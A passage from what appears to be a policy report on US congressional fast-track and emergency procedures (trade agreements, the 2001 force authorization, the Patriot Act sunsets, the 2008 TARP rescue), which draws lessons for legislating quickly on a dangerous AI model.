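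Section 151 then requires the leaders of both parties to introduce the bill in each chamber on the day it arrives, or on the chamber's next sitting day, even if they dislike it. It gives a committee 45 days to consider the bill. If the committee has not reported it by then, the bill moves to the full chamber without a petition or a vote. The full chamber has another 15 days to hold its final vote.

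Any House member can move to take up the bill, so the Rules Committee cannot keep it off the floor. Neither chamber can debate the motion to take up the bill, and debate on the bill itself is limited to 20 hours, so senators cannot filibuster either one. The bill then needs only a simple majority to pass.

Members cannot amend the bill at any stage, and the Act forbids a presiding officer to entertain a request to lift this ban by unanimous consent. One reason for the ban is that an amended bill might no longer match what the foreign government agreed to. Another, common to fast-track bills, is that the two chambers might otherwise pass different texts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Implementing Bills for Trade Agreements*, Congress has never found an effective way to make the chambers agree on a single text by a deadline.

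Most trade agreements change tariffs, which raise revenue, and the Constitution requires revenue bills to start in the House. The Senate therefore waits for the House bill, and the longest possible timetable is as follows:

| Stage | Maximum time |
|---|---|
| House committees | 45 days |
| House floor | 15 days |
| Senate committees, after the House bill arrives | 15 days |
| Senate floor | 15 days |
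| Total | 90 days |

Only days when the chamber is in session count toward these limits, so the full 90 days can take more than half a year. A chamber must also adopt a motion to take up the bill, and the Congressional Research Service is unsure whether anything could force a vote if the chamber kept refusing to do so. A bill still unfinished at the end of a two-year Congress expires.

Congress rarely needs the full 90 days. The House usually adopts a special rule that keeps the ban on amendments and allows much less debate than the statute does. The Senate relies more on the statutory limits because they rule out a filibuster.

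### Mock markups

Congress first used the procedure for the Tokyo Round, a set of trade talks that ran from 1973 to 1979. The committees could not amend the bill once the president had submitted it, so they amended it beforehand in what became the "mock markup". Every later trade bill went through one until 2008.

In a mock markup, much as in an ordinary one, the committee considers a draft that it or the administration has written, and members propose amendments and vote on them. Administration officials often take part. Afterward, the committee sends its preferred text to the president. In the early years, the two committees then held a "mock conference" to settle their differences. More recently, each has sent its own version and left the administration to combine them in consultation with both.

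President Carter submitted the Tokyo Round agreements and their bill on June 19, 1979. The House passed the bill on July 11 by 395 votes to 7, and the Senate on July 23 by 90 to 4, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. The Trade Agreements Act of 1979 rewrote American law on dumping and customs valuation, and finally abolished the American Selling Price. Congress passed the bill in less than five weeks because members had done most of their arguing before Carter submitted it.

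The 1974 Act does not mention mock markups, and a president can ignore the text they produce. But he has a practical reason to respect it, since the committees can help take the bill off the fast track. Under the 2015 statute, an implementing bill loses its special treatment if both chambers pass disapproval resolutions within 60 days of each other, and only the committees can bring those resolutions to the floor. In the 1980s Senator Max Baucus threatened to use an earlier version of this procedure against a planned agreement with Canada, and the Reagan administration made side deals with several senators to prevent its use.

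#### Is a vote without amendments weak scrutiny?

Public Citizen thinks the mock markup is a poor substitute for a real markup, citing the 1979 Act as an example. The agreements included a code on government purchasing that conflicted with laws favoring American suppliers. Union representatives unsuccessfully asked the committees to remove such matters from the bill. In the 1974 Act, Congress had told the president to seek international labor standards, but the final agreements had none that Public Citizen considers meaningful. Members who objected could only reject the results of six years of talks. The group doubts that most members knew how far they were restricting their own power over government purchasing.

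The notice periods can also be less useful than they look, because an agreement can change after Congress is notified. The Reagan administration gave Congress 90 days' notice of the Canadian agreement, in October 1987, and signed it in January 1988. Public Citizen cites the trade scholar I. M. Destler, who found that negotiators settled major provisions between those dates.

The Congressional Research Service takes a more favorable view, arguing that the requirements for notice, reports and consultation may give Congress control comparable in many respects to what it has over ordinary bills. Members can shape an agreement before it is signed, whereas a floor amendment after signature would require reopening the talks. The ban on amendments also takes less power from House members than it seems to, because the House has long barred floor amendments to most revenue bills.

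The reply is convincing for members of the two committees, who see drafts, meet negotiators and vote on changes. That is more scrutiny than many ordinary bills receive. It is much less convincing for the several hundred other members, who have a right to briefings but mostly first see the bill when they can no longer change it. Even the committees usually hold their mock markup after negotiations have finished, so they can change how American law implements the agreement far more easily than the agreement itself.

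Of the elements of scrutiny set out earlier, trade fast-track preserves reading time and outside evidence quite well. It moves amendment into two committees and guarantees a vote. All of this assumes that the president consults before submitting a bill.

### Colombia, April 2008

On April 7, 2008, President George W. Bush telephoned Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker of the House, to say he was sending Congress a trade agreement with Colombia. She advised against it and asked for more time, according to the *Pelosi Statement on House Removing Timetable* (2008). Bush sent the agreement anyway, without a mock markup, and the House then had 60 sitting days to vote.

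By Thursday, House Democrats had stopped the fast-track timetable for the Colombia trade agreement. The Rules Committee approved the resolution to do so on Wednesday in a party-line vote, according to Roll Call's *House Rules Committee Rams Through Fast-Track Changes for Colombia* (2008). The next day the House debated it for an hour, with no amendments allowed, and passed it 224 to 195. Six Republicans voted for it and ten Democrats against, according to The Washington Times (2008).

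The one-sentence resolution, *H. Res. 1092* (2008), provides that two parts of section 151 "shall not apply" to the Colombia bill. One contained the deadlines for the committee and the final vote, and the other let any member call the bill up. The ban on amendments stayed in place, though it no longer mattered much.

In the debate, printed in the Congressional Record as *Relating to the Consideration of H.R. 5724* (2008), the Republican David Dreier accused Democrats of breaking a bargain in which Congress had asked for consultation in exchange for a timely vote. Officials had met with members 160 times before and during the talks and nearly 450 times since August 2007, and had taken 55 members to Colombia. Charles Rangel, the Democratic chairman of Ways and Means, replied that Bush had not consulted the committee before sending the bill, and that hardly any member of either party knew what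 was in it.

Both men could have been right, because hundreds of meetings do not amount to an agreement on the text or the date of a vote. A mock markup would have shown whether there was one. But several of the Democrats' objections were unrelated to procedure, so more consultation might not have overcome them. Some members opposed the agreement because of the murders of trade unionists in Colombia, and Louise Slaughter, who chaired the Rules Committee, argued that a weak economy made it the wrong time for a trade deal.

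Nobody could go to court to restore the timetable. Section 151 recognizes the constitutional right of either chamber to change its rules "at any time", and Democrats cited that clause in their defense. Congress included the clause because the Constitution lets each chamber make its own rules, and a statute cannot take that power away. The House could also stop the bill in both chambers, because it was a revenue bill and the Senate had to wait for the House to send it over.

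Neither chamber took up the bill again before that Congress ended. In 2011, after the Obama administration had agreed on a plan with Colombia to protect trade unionists, both committees held mock markups. President Obama submitted a new bill on October 3, and both chambers passed it on October 12. The standing rules were the same ones that had failed to produce a vote in 2008, but the House now had different leaders, who wanted the vote.

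In 2008, Public Citizen knew of no other case in which a chamber had removed the timetable for a trade agreement. This suggests that breaking the rules does political damage, even if no court imposes a penalty. Dreier warned, for example, that allies would stop trusting American promises.

### An authority that keeps lapsing

The fast track for trade also has a time limit. Section 151 is permanent, but it applies only to agreements that a president makes while a separate authority is in force. Supporters now call that authority "trade promotion authority". The 1974 Act granted it for five years, the 1979 Act renewed it for eight more, and a 1988 Act renewed it again. Congress then extended it to April 1994 so that negotiators could finish the talks that created the World Trade Organization.

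Presidents have been without the authority for about two-thirds of the time since April 1994. Congress did not renew it until 2002, let it lapse again in 2007, and restored it in 2015. It expired in July 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA)*.

The authority was still lapsed in November 2026, when Desirée LeClercq, a law professor and former US trade official, discussed it in *Democrats won Congress. Now they must win back trade policy* (2026). She blames both parties. President Trump used the authority once, for the agreement with Mexico and Canada that replaced NAFTA, and President Biden never used it. Both relied on old tariff statutes that let them act without a vote in Congress. LeClercq argues that Congress gave up its main say in trade talks by letting the authority lapse, which led to a series of rushed deals. Negotiators completed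 one with Cambodia within months in 2025.

The need for renewal gives Congress a regular chance to set new conditions, as it did in 2002 and 2015. But an expiry date is risky for an emergency procedure. Trade talks can be delayed until renewal, but a government facing a dangerous AI system while the procedure has lapsed would have no guaranteed vote.

### Tariffs without a vote

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president regulate imports after declaring a national emergency. In February 2025 Trump began using it to impose tariffs, and he extended them to most of the world that April.

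Congress can try to end such an emergency by joint resolution, which a committee has 15 calendar days to deal with. In March 2025 House leaders made sure that members would not have to vote on ending the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada. The House adopted a special rule under which no remaining day of that year's session would count as a calendar day for such resolutions. A House majority had also suspended a deadline in 2008, but to block something the president wanted rather than to protect him from a vote.

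The Supreme Court ended the tariffs in February 2026, when it held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the 1977 Act does not authorize a president to impose tariffs. By then the government had been collecting some of them for about a year. In November, importers were still pursuing refunds that Fortune put at $166 billion. A court can overturn a misuse of delegated power, but the order may already have had most of its effect by the time the judges rule.

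After the ruling, Trump turned to section 122 of the 1974 Act, which has much tighter limits. It allows an import surcharge of up to 15% to address large and serious balance-of-payments deficits, which arise, roughly, when a country pays far more abroad than it receives. The surcharge expires after at most 150 days unless Congress extends it by statute.

Section 122 is therefore close to an interim power. The surcharge ends if Congress does nothing, whereas an emergency under the 1977 Act can continue as long as the president renews it each year. But section 122 doesn't guarantee Congress a vote on extending the surcharge, so a Senate minority could block an extension that most members wanted.

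Its time limit may also be weaker than it looks. Shortly before the 150 days were due to run out on July 24, 2026, industry insiders told Bridges, in *Trump's global tariffs set to expire soon*, that the administration could impose the tariffs again under the same section or replace them under a different law after an investigation into 60 countries. The 1974 text doesn't explicitly ban a second surcharge immediately after the first. A deadline of this kind protects Congress only if the president can't renew the tariffs or use another statute to replace them.

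Members of both parties have tried to take back some of these powers, as Smitson (2026) describes in *A Decade of Bipartisan Attempts at Tariff Reform*. A president could veto any such reform.

### What carries over to AI

Congress could copy much of section 151 into a procedure for AI. Automatic discharge and a cap on debate would work for any bill that Congress can describe in advance, and they would let a simple majority of senators pass it. Section 151's deadlines are far too long for an emergency, but Congress could shorten a 45-day deadline to two days.

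It could not shorten the consultation as easily. Negotiators had finished the Colombia agreement about two years before Bush sent it to Congress, so members had plenty of time to study it. In an AI emergency, officials might have a day to draft a bill, and no committee would have held a mock markup. Committees could examine a bill drafted before an emergency, but they would have to guess what kind of emergency it was for.

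The case for banning amendments is also weaker. A bill to shut down one company's model would not usually implement an agreement with a foreign government, so amending it would not break a promise to anyone. The remaining reason for a ban is that the two chambers might pass different texts and lose days reconciling them. That may justify a strict limit on amendments, but perhaps not a ban.

On trade, presidents use the fast track when they need Congress to change the law, but neglect it when an older statute lets them act alone. In June 2026, the Commerce Department could likewise use existing law to restrict two AI models by letter. Guaranteed votes on AI orders would change little if officials could still get the same result under export law.

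## The force authorization and the Patriot Act of 2001

After terrorists killed nearly 3,000 people on September 11, 2001, Congress passed two laws that gave the executive lasting new powers. It authorized military force within three days. Just over six weeks after the attacks, it passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers. Congress used one-off procedures to fast-track both laws. It set an expiry date for part of the Patriot Act but none for the force authorization.

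### Three days to authorize a war

On September 12 the White House gave congressional leaders a draft joint resolution. It would have let President George W. Bush use force against those responsible for the attacks, and also "to deter and pre-empt any future acts of terrorism or aggression". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Authorization for Use of Military Force in Response to the 9/11 Attacks* (2007), the second part would apparently have let him attack any country, group or person in the world, with no time limit and without asking Congress again.

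The leaders of both parties negotiated the text directly with the White House, so no committee examined it. Key legislators strongly opposed the part about future terrorism and aggression, and the negotiators dropped it within two days.

Tom Daschle, the Senate majority leader in 2001, wrote in 2005 that the administration had also tried to add the words "in the United States and" minutes before the vote. That would have let the president use the new power at home, possibly against American citizens. Daschle said he refused, though the official record of the debate doesn't mention the episode.

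On Friday, September 14, senators discussed the final text at party meetings that ended at 10:15 a.m., and they passed it before 11, 98 to 0. They had agreed to hold no more votes until the middle of the following week, so the House could either accept the Senate's text that day or amend it and wait. House members debated for several hours and rejected a motion by John Tierney, a Massachusetts Democrat, that would have required the president to report every 60 days. Late that evening they passed the resolution 420 to 1. Barbara Lee, a California Democrat, cast the only vote against it, saying she was convinced that military action would not prevent further terrorism (The Washington Times, 2025). Bush signed the resolution on September 18.

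The operative sentence of the force authorization is only 60 words long. It lets the president use "all necessary and appropriate force" against any nation, organization or person that "he determines" planned, authorized, committed or aided the September 11 attacks, or harbored those responsible. The force must be intended to prevent more international terrorism by the same parties.

### How later presidents used it

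Before 2001, Congress had authorized force against countries, but never against "organizations" or "persons". The 2001 law didn't name any, so presidents had to work out whom it covered. It clearly covered al Qaeda and the Taliban. Later administrations added "associated forces", a phrase that does not appear in the law. In 2014 the Obama administration relied on the law to fight the Islamic State, which al Qaeda had publicly disowned earlier that year.

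More than 17 years after the vote, Human Rights First, an advocacy group, counted military operations under the law in at least seven countries. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that some experts say several of the operations went well beyond what Congress intended.

The Bush administration's lawyers also cited the law as authority for electronic surveillance at home without approval from the special court that normally authorizes spying for foreign intelligence. Daschle published his account the same month the press revealed this program. If he was right, the administration had claimed some of the domestic power that he had refused to write into the text.

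Courts set some limits, but slowly. In 2006, in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld*, the Supreme Court rejected the military commissions Bush had set up to try detainees. It held that Congress had at most authorized commissions that followed military law and the law of war, according to the National Constitution Center's *Looking back authorizing military force after the 9/11 attacks*.

Narrowing the first draft probably still mattered. Bush went back to Congress in 2002 for authority to invade Iraq, which he might not have needed if the words about future "aggression" had stayed in. Later presidents had to connect each new enemy to the attacks of 2001, which the White House draft wouldn't have required. But since the law lets the president determine who is covered and never expires, a president could use even a weak connection to justify years of fighting.

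Ending the authorization takes another law, which the president can veto. In September 2025 the House was preparing to debate repealing two other authorizations, for the 1991 Gulf War and the Iraq War that began in 2003. The much broader 2001 authorization remained in force, as the military news site Task & Purpose pointed out. Representatives Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, and Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced a bill to repeal it in December 2025, but the bill has not progressed, and the authorization was still in force in 2026. Congress can object to a president's use of force without passing a law, but such objections may have little effect. In June 2026 both chambers adopted a war powers resolution on Iran, which the White House said had "no significance", according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026).

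An emergency law against one AI model could grow in the same way if it also covered "related" models and let an official decide which ones were related.

### The Patriot Act: a unanimous bill and its replacement

The Senate first voted on new surveillance powers on September 13, attaching them to a spending bill after about half an hour of debate. Senators had received the text only 30 minutes before the debate, as Wong (2005) recounts in *The making of the USA PATRIOT ACT I*. Attorney General John Ashcroft delivered a broader proposal to Congress on September 19.

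Four Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee objected to marking up a bill after a single hearing with Ashcroft. The committee's staff then worked through weekends on a bipartisan compromise. On October 3, after more than six hours of debate, the committee approved the bill 36 to 0, according to a news release from the House Judiciary Committee (2001). The committee often split along party lines, so a unanimous vote was unusual. The committee's bill included a two-year sunset clause.

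The full House never voted on that text. The Senate passed its own bill, which had no sunset clause, by 96 to 1 on the night of October 11. Overnight, House Republican leaders and administration officials put together a substitute based on the Senate's version. According to the House Judiciary Committee majority staff's *Description of the latest version of the PATRIOT Act* (2001), the negotiators started with the Senate bill, bargained over a few major issues, and dropped most House provisions that the Senate bill lacked.

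The core surveillance powers were much the same in both versions, but the substitute weakened or dropped some of the committee's safeguards. The committee's bill required a court's approval before prosecutors could share secret grand jury material with intelligence agencies, while the substitute let them share it first and tell the court afterward. The substitute also omitted a rule that would have kept some illegally obtained evidence out of court, and it extended the sunset from two years to five.

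#### A bill "still warm" from the copier

The Rules Committee learned of the new bill at 7 a.m. on October 12. Peter DeFazio, an Oregon Democrat, told the House that his copy was "still warm", according to the debate record on GovInfo. Another member said the bill was 187 pages long. When a colleague asked how it differed from the committee's bill, John Linder, the Republican managing the debate, gave a brief summary and admitted that he had not read the provisions himself.

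Peter Deutsch, a Florida Democrat who supported the substitute, replied that it had been available since 8 a.m. and that members had known the main issues for weeks. Much of the text was indeed familiar, but few members could work through 187 pages of amendments to other statutes in a morning to find what had changed overnight.

Shortly after noon, the House voted 216 to 205 to let a simple majority, instead of the usual two-thirds, take up the bill that day. The special rule allowed an hour of debate and no amendments, as the record on GovInfo shows. The House then passed the bill 337 to 79, according to Voteview.

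Several members had asked for a weekend to read the bill. Linder said leaders wanted to avoid a conference committee so the president could have the new powers as soon as possible. But the bill took another two weeks to become law, because negotiators from both chambers still had to settle their differences. They could have started from the committee's unanimous bill, so it is hard to see what the House gained by voting that Friday.

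The extra time improved the law. The negotiators moved the sunset forward a year, to December 31, 2005, and added measures against money laundering. One negotiator told the House on October 23 that the new bill was better than the one it had passed on October 12 (House debate, GovInfo). Patrick Leahy, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, also supported the new bill but complained that House leaders had broken a promise to hold a formal conference.

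The House passed the final version on October 24 by 357 to 66, under suspension of the rules, so members again could not amend it. The next day, the Senate set aside about five hours for debate and passed it 98 to 1, with Russ Feingold, a Wisconsin Democrat, voting against. Bush signed it on October 26, 45 days after the attacks. Congress had changed much of the administration's proposal but still gave it most of the powers it wanted. The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule also saw this pattern in the financial crisis of 2008.

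### What the sunset clause covered

The sunset clause applied only to the part of the Act on surveillance, and not to all of that. The Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset* lists 16 temporary provisions. Two of them later caused most of the controversy:

- Section 206 allowed "roving" wiretaps for foreign intelligence, which follow a target who changes phones.
- Section 215 let the FBI ask the foreign intelligence court to order anyone to hand over "any tangible thing" for an intelligence or terrorism investigation. Earlier law covered only records from carriers, hotels, storage companies and vehicle rental firms, and required specific facts linking the person to a foreign power.

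Eleven other provisions in the same part were permanent. One allowed "sneak and peek" searches, in which agents search a property and tell the owner later. The sunset also exempted investigations begun and crimes committed before the expiry date.

Some of the temporary provisions protected the public. One, which let people sue the government for certain privacy violations and exposed officials to discipline, would have lapsed along with the powers it was meant to restrain. A drafter with more time might have separated the safeguards from the powers.

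### Nearly two decades of deadlines

Congress met the first deadline by postponing it, and did so repeatedly afterward. The dates below come mostly from Liu (2021), in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*:

| Expiry date | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2005 | Postponed it twice, to March 10, 2006 |
| March 10, 2006 | Made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent and renewed sections 206 and 215 to the end of 2009 |
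| December 31, 2009 | Postponed it three times, to May 27, 2011 |
| May 27, 2011 | Renewed the sections to June 1, 2015 |
| June 1, 2015 | Missed the deadline, then renewed them a day later with new limits |
| December 15, 2019 | Postponed it to March 15, 2020 |
| March 15, 2020 | Let them lapse |

A "lone wolf" provision from 2004 had the same deadlines. It allowed surveillance of foreigners suspected of terrorism even if no evidence tied them to a foreign group or government.

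As the first deadline approached in December 2005, Senate Democrats and a few Republicans filibustered the renewal, and the Senate agreed to extend the powers for six months while talks continued. James Sensenbrenner, the Republican who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, got the extension cut to five weeks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Patriot Act Extension Is Cut From 6 Months to 5 Weeks*. The law Congress passed in March 2006 let recipients of section 215 orders challenge them in the intelligence court. It also required the government to tell that court, normally within ten days, when a roving wiretap moved to a new phone or place.

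However, members of Congress had little evidence for judging the powers. *The Patriot Act and the Surveillance Society* describes the debate as taking place in "virtually complete darkness" because the administration released almost no details of how it had used them.

#### The phone records program

The lack of information mattered even more after 2006, when the government began using section 215 orders to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records showed which numbers people called, when and for how long, but not what they said. Congress extended section 215 four times between 2009 and 2011 without the public knowing about the program. A sunset clause can force members to vote on a power, but they may still vote without an informed public debate if the executive keeps secret how it uses that power.

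In the summer of 2013, newspapers revealed the program by publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor. Section 215 was due to expire in June 2015, so its supporters needed a new vote to keep it and could not just block reform. This gave critics leverage. A federal appeals court added to the pressure that May by ruling that section 215 did not authorize bulk collection.

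The provisions lapsed for a day before Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act on June 2. The act required each request to name something specific, such as a person, an account or a device, so the government could no longer request all records from one phone company or one state. In terrorism cases, it could still collect the call records of a suspect and of the people the suspect had been in contact with. In 2018 the National Security Agency announced that it was deleting three years of call records collected under this narrower program, after phone companies sent it data it had no authority to receive.

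#### The lapse of 2020

On March 11, 2020, four days before the next deadline, the House passed a renewal that would have ended the call records program. Congress was preoccupied with the coronavirus, and the powers expired before the Senate passed a bill. In May the Senate passed an amended version. The House asked for a conference, but the two chambers never agreed on a text. The Congressional Research Service (2024) still listed the provisions as expired.

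When the powers lapsed, the law on business records and roving wiretaps reverted to its wording of October 25, 2001, the day before Bush signed the Patriot Act. Officials had for years called these powers critical, according to *Government FISA Authorities Sunset With No Clear Path For Reauthorization (2020)*. It is hard to tell how much officials lost, because they could keep using the powers in investigations that had begun before the deadline.

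Both chambers voted in 2020 to keep some version of the powers, but the powers expired because members could not agree on the details. The force authorization has no expiry date, so disagreement in Congress keeps it in force. An expiry date set in 2001 might only have led to the same run of short extensions, but a president fighting the Islamic State would have needed a majority in each chamber to keep the authority.

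## The 2008 bank rescue (TARP)

In September 2008 the US Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to buy bad mortgage investments from banks. Thirteen days later, President George W. Bush signed the law creating the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). Congress added many more safeguards to this law than it had to the 2001 force authorization. But ten days after the signing, Treasury began spending the money on something quite different from what members had debated.

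### A plan without a bill

By early 2008, American house prices were falling and banks were losing money on securities backed by home loans. According to the think tank Brookings (2018), Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked his staff in February to explore options with the Federal Reserve. The work became more urgent in March, when the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed over a weekend.

Two of Paulson's advisers, Phillip Swagel and Neel Kashkari, wrote a memo known as "Break the Glass", after the glass that covers a fire alarm. It went through more than a dozen versions that spring. In April, Paulson took both men to present the plan to Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, as Bank Director's *Break the Glass* recounts. The memo set out four options, which Swagel (2009) later described in a long insider's account of the crisis:

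- buy the bad mortgage securities from the banks
- insure those securities against losses
- buy stakes in the banks themselves, which would give them more capital, the cushion that absorbs losses before a bank fails
- refinance risky home loans into loans guaranteed by the government

The advisers envisioned a $500 billion fund. All four options needed an act of Congress, but the memo was a list of policies, not a bill drafted in advance.

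Treasury didn't ask Congress for the fund that spring. The economy was still growing, and Swagel found it "unimaginable" that members would agree. He also thought Treasury would have to start using such a fund as soon as it existed. Paulson and Bernanke could propose it only by announcing that the financial system was on the verge of collapse, and "by then it could well be too late".

This is a problem for any plan to legislate before an emergency, because legislators may not be persuaded until the emergency happens. But it doesn't explain why officials had no bill ready. They could have drafted one privately in April, yet the proposal they sent Congress in September was only three pages long.

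Congress did fast-track a different rescue that summer. On Sunday, July 13, Paulson asked for power to support Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that guaranteed a large share of American home loans. The bill became law 17 days later and let Treasury buy the companies' securities until the end of 2009, in any amount the national debt limit allowed. Paulson hoped that having this power would calm investors, so that he would never need to use it.

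Treasury's advisers then found that both companies looked deeply insolvent. On September 7 their regulator took control of them under another power from the July law, which let it act without consulting Congress. According to Swagel, nobody had considered using that power so soon.

### Three pages for $700 billion

The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on September 15. The next day the Federal Reserve lent money to the large insurer AIG to keep it from failing. A money market fund, which savers treat as almost as safe as a bank account, lost so much on Lehman's debt that its shares fell below their standard value. Investors withdrew about $200 billion from such funds in two weeks. The funds had been big buyers of commercial paper, the short-term debt many companies use to cover everyday costs, and some companies told Treasury they might not be able to pay their staff.

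On September 17 Paulson told his staff that any large rescue needed Congress's explicit endorsement. He ruled out looking for a loophole, such as reinterpreting the July law to use $300 billion that Congress had set aside for struggling homeowners. In June 2026 the Commerce Department made the opposite choice when it relied on an old export statute to restrict two AI models.

Officials still used existing powers to buy time. On September 19, Treasury used an emergency fund it already controlled to guarantee money market funds, and the Federal Reserve announced loans to relieve the same funds. These measures partly served as an interim power, though they did not depend on a later vote. The U.S. Congress (2008) responded in the rescue law by requiring Treasury to repay the emergency fund and banning it from using the fund for another guarantee of this kind.

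Paulson and Bernanke met congressional leaders on the evening of Thursday, September 18, and asked for authority to buy the banks' bad assets. The proposal Treasury sent on Saturday would have let the Secretary buy up to $700 billion of mortgage-related assets over two years, on whatever terms he chose. Under Section 8, his decisions "may not be reviewed by any court of law or any administrative agency". The powers had virtually no precedent in American history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bailout tab*.

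Murphy and Webel (2008), in *Proposal to Allow Treasury to Buy Mortgage-Related Assets to Address Financial Instability*, pointed out that the text required the Secretary to consider the stability of the markets and the protection of taxpayers but defined neither. It also left the prices to him. A revised draft on Sunday added some help for homeowners and allowed the Secretary to buy any other financial instrument if he thought the purchase necessary for financial stability and had consulted the chairman of the Federal Reserve.

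Swagel says the three pages were only a starting point for negotiation, but he concedes that sending such a bare text was a communication mistake. It set off a huge controversy over section 8, which Treasury then lost.

### A defeat and a larger bill

Paulson and Bernanke testified in public on September 23 and 24. The heads of the agencies that regulate securities markets and housing finance also testified at the September 23 hearing, the U.S. Senate's *Turmoil in U.S. Credit Markets* (2008). Experts made much of their criticism outside Congress. Economists, many of them at the University of Chicago, attacked the plan to buy assets, and Swagel answered them in a post on another economist's blog. As far as he knew, nobody else published a detailed defense at the time.

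Negotiators had a draft by Sunday, September 28. It was 110 pages long, according to beSpacific, a site that tracks government documents. The House's web server was unavailable, so the Library of Congress hosted copies of the draft and a summary. The Rules Committee filed its rule for the debate at 12:02 a.m. on Monday, according to the record on GovInfo. The White House was already praising the agreement in *A Strong Bipartisan Proposal to Stabilize Our Financial System* (2008).

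The House rejected the bill that day, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by almost 9%.

Senators took up an enlarged version on Wednesday. It raised the federal deposit insurance limit from $100,000 to $250,000 (Congressional Record, 2008). It also contained rules on insurance coverage for mental illness, and the full title of the *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* mentions incentives for energy production, the extension of expiring provisions and tax relief for individuals. These measures had little to do with failing banks, but they presumably gave some members another reason to vote yes.

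Both chambers had passed the enlarged bill by Friday, October 3, and Bush signed it as soon as it reached him. Because Congress fast-tracked the rescue by one-off decisions, the limit meant to keep unrelated provisions out of trade bills did not apply, and leaders could add whatever might win votes. Members who wanted to save the banks had to accept the tax measures too.

### What Congress changed

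The Act kept the total of $700 billion and changed most of the conditions around it:

| | Treasury's request, September 20 | The Act, October 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $700 billion at once | $250 billion at once, the rest in two installments |
| What Treasury can buy | Mortgage-related assets | The same, plus any other financial instrument it considers necessary for stability |
| Court review | None | Normal standard of review, but very few injunctions |
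| Oversight | Reports to Congress | Reports to Congress, auditors, an inspector general, a congressional panel and a board of officials |
| First report to Congress | Within three months of first use, then every six months | Within 60 days of first use, then every 30 days |
| Executive pay | No limits | Some limits at banks that take part |
| Taxpayers' share of any gains | Gains on the assets only | Also warrants, which are rights to buy the bank's shares at a set price |
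| Expiry of the power to buy | Two years | End of 2009, or up to two years if the Secretary certifies the need |

#### The courts

Under section 119 of the Act, a court can overturn a decision by the Secretary if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or against the law, which is the normal standard for a federal agency. But the section makes it very hard to stop a purchase, because judges can issue an injunction against the program's main activities only to remedy a violation of the Constitution. Even that injunction does not take effect immediately, and the Secretary can keep it on hold by going to a higher court within three days.

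So a judge could rule that Treasury had bought something unlawfully, but probably only after the sale. This may be tolerable in a program that hands out money, because a bank can refuse to take part. Swagel stresses that the government had no legal power to force capital on a healthy bank. The same limits on court review would be much harsher in a law that lets officials shut down a company's AI model, since the company could not refuse and might lose its customers before a court ruled.

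#### Executive pay and warrants

Executive pay and warrants took up most of the negotiation. When Treasury bought assets directly from a bank and received a meaningful stake in return, the bank could not reward its top five executives for taking excessive risks or give them large payments for leaving, and it had to recover bonuses based on false accounts. The rules for assets bought at auction were weaker. They applied only to banks that sold more than $300 million of assets, and they banned only new contracts that included large payments for leaving.

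Swagel calls these limits fairly modest, and Congress later tightened them. Under the amended *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008*, a company that received $500 million or more generally cannot pay bonuses to its senior executives or its next 20 best-paid employees until it has repaid the aid. Bonuses it had promised in a written contract by February 11, 2009 are exempt. Congress thus revised a part of the law it had written in a hurry, without needing a sunset clause to make it do so.

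#### The overseers

Congress assigned several bodies to oversee the program. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had to report at least every 60 days, and Treasury had to give the office's auditors space inside the department. A special inspector general could audit and investigate purchases. Congressional leaders of both parties chose the five members of the Congressional Oversight Panel, which was to report every 30 days once the program had begun.

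These bodies could demand documents and publish what they found, but none of them could stop a purchase. The Act also created a Financial Stability Oversight Board with some power to make sure the program followed the law. The Treasury Secretary was one of the five officials on the board, so he was reviewing his own decisions, though the Act barred him from being its chair.

### Releasing the money in installments

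Section 115 was the most original part of the Act. It let Treasury have up to $250 billion outstanding immediately, and up to $350 billion once the president certified that it was needed, without another vote in Congress. To go beyond $350 billion, the president had to send Congress a report on how Treasury would use the money. Treasury would then get access to the full $700 billion after 15 days unless Congress enacted a joint resolution to block it.

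Standing fast-track rules guaranteed that members could vote on that resolution. The Congressional Research Service's *"Fast Track" Procedures to Disapprove Additional Funds* (2009) sets out the steps and estimates the dates for the report that Bush sent on January 12, 2009:

| Step | Deadline after the president's report | Date in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Congress returns if it is away | 2 days | January 14 |
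| Members introduce a resolution | 3 days | January 15 |
| A House committee reports the resolution or loses control of it | 5 days | January 17 |
| Senators can move to take up the resolution | Days 4 to 6 | January 16 to 18 |
| The House can move to take up the resolution | Day 6, later extended | January 22 |
| Congress must have enacted the resolution | 15 days | January 27 |

The Act fixed the resolution's title and its single sentence of text and barred amendments, so nobody could attach anything else to it. The Senate skipped the committee stage. Debate could last at most two hours in the House and ten in the Senate, and a simple majority in each chamber could pass the resolution. The time the president spent deciding whether to sign it did not count toward the deadline, so he could not defeat it by waiting.

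Two details of the 2008 Act are worth copying for an AI emergency. Unlike the trade rules, the Act counts calendar days, and it requires leaders to call members back within two days if Congress has adjourned. A recall rule like this would have mattered in the fall of 2026, when the House left early to campaign.

The mechanism's weakness is that under section 115 Treasury got the money if Congress was too divided or slow to act, whereas a trade agreement needs the approval of both chambers. The president would also probably veto a resolution rejecting his own administration's plan. Representative Jack Brooks had objected to a similar procedure in 1988, saying it let "as few as 34 Senators, working with one Chief Executive", overrule everyone else in Congress, because 34 Senate votes are enough to sustain a veto.

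One argument for releasing the money by default is that if Treasury had needed a vote of approval, a deadlock in the middle of a bank panic could have cut off the rescue halfway through. Defenders of such procedures also say they give a president the flexibility he needs while Congress keeps the right to overrule him. Which default is better depends on whether it would be worse to stop a necessary program or to continue a bad one, and Congress has to decide that before it knows whether the program will be necessary or bad.

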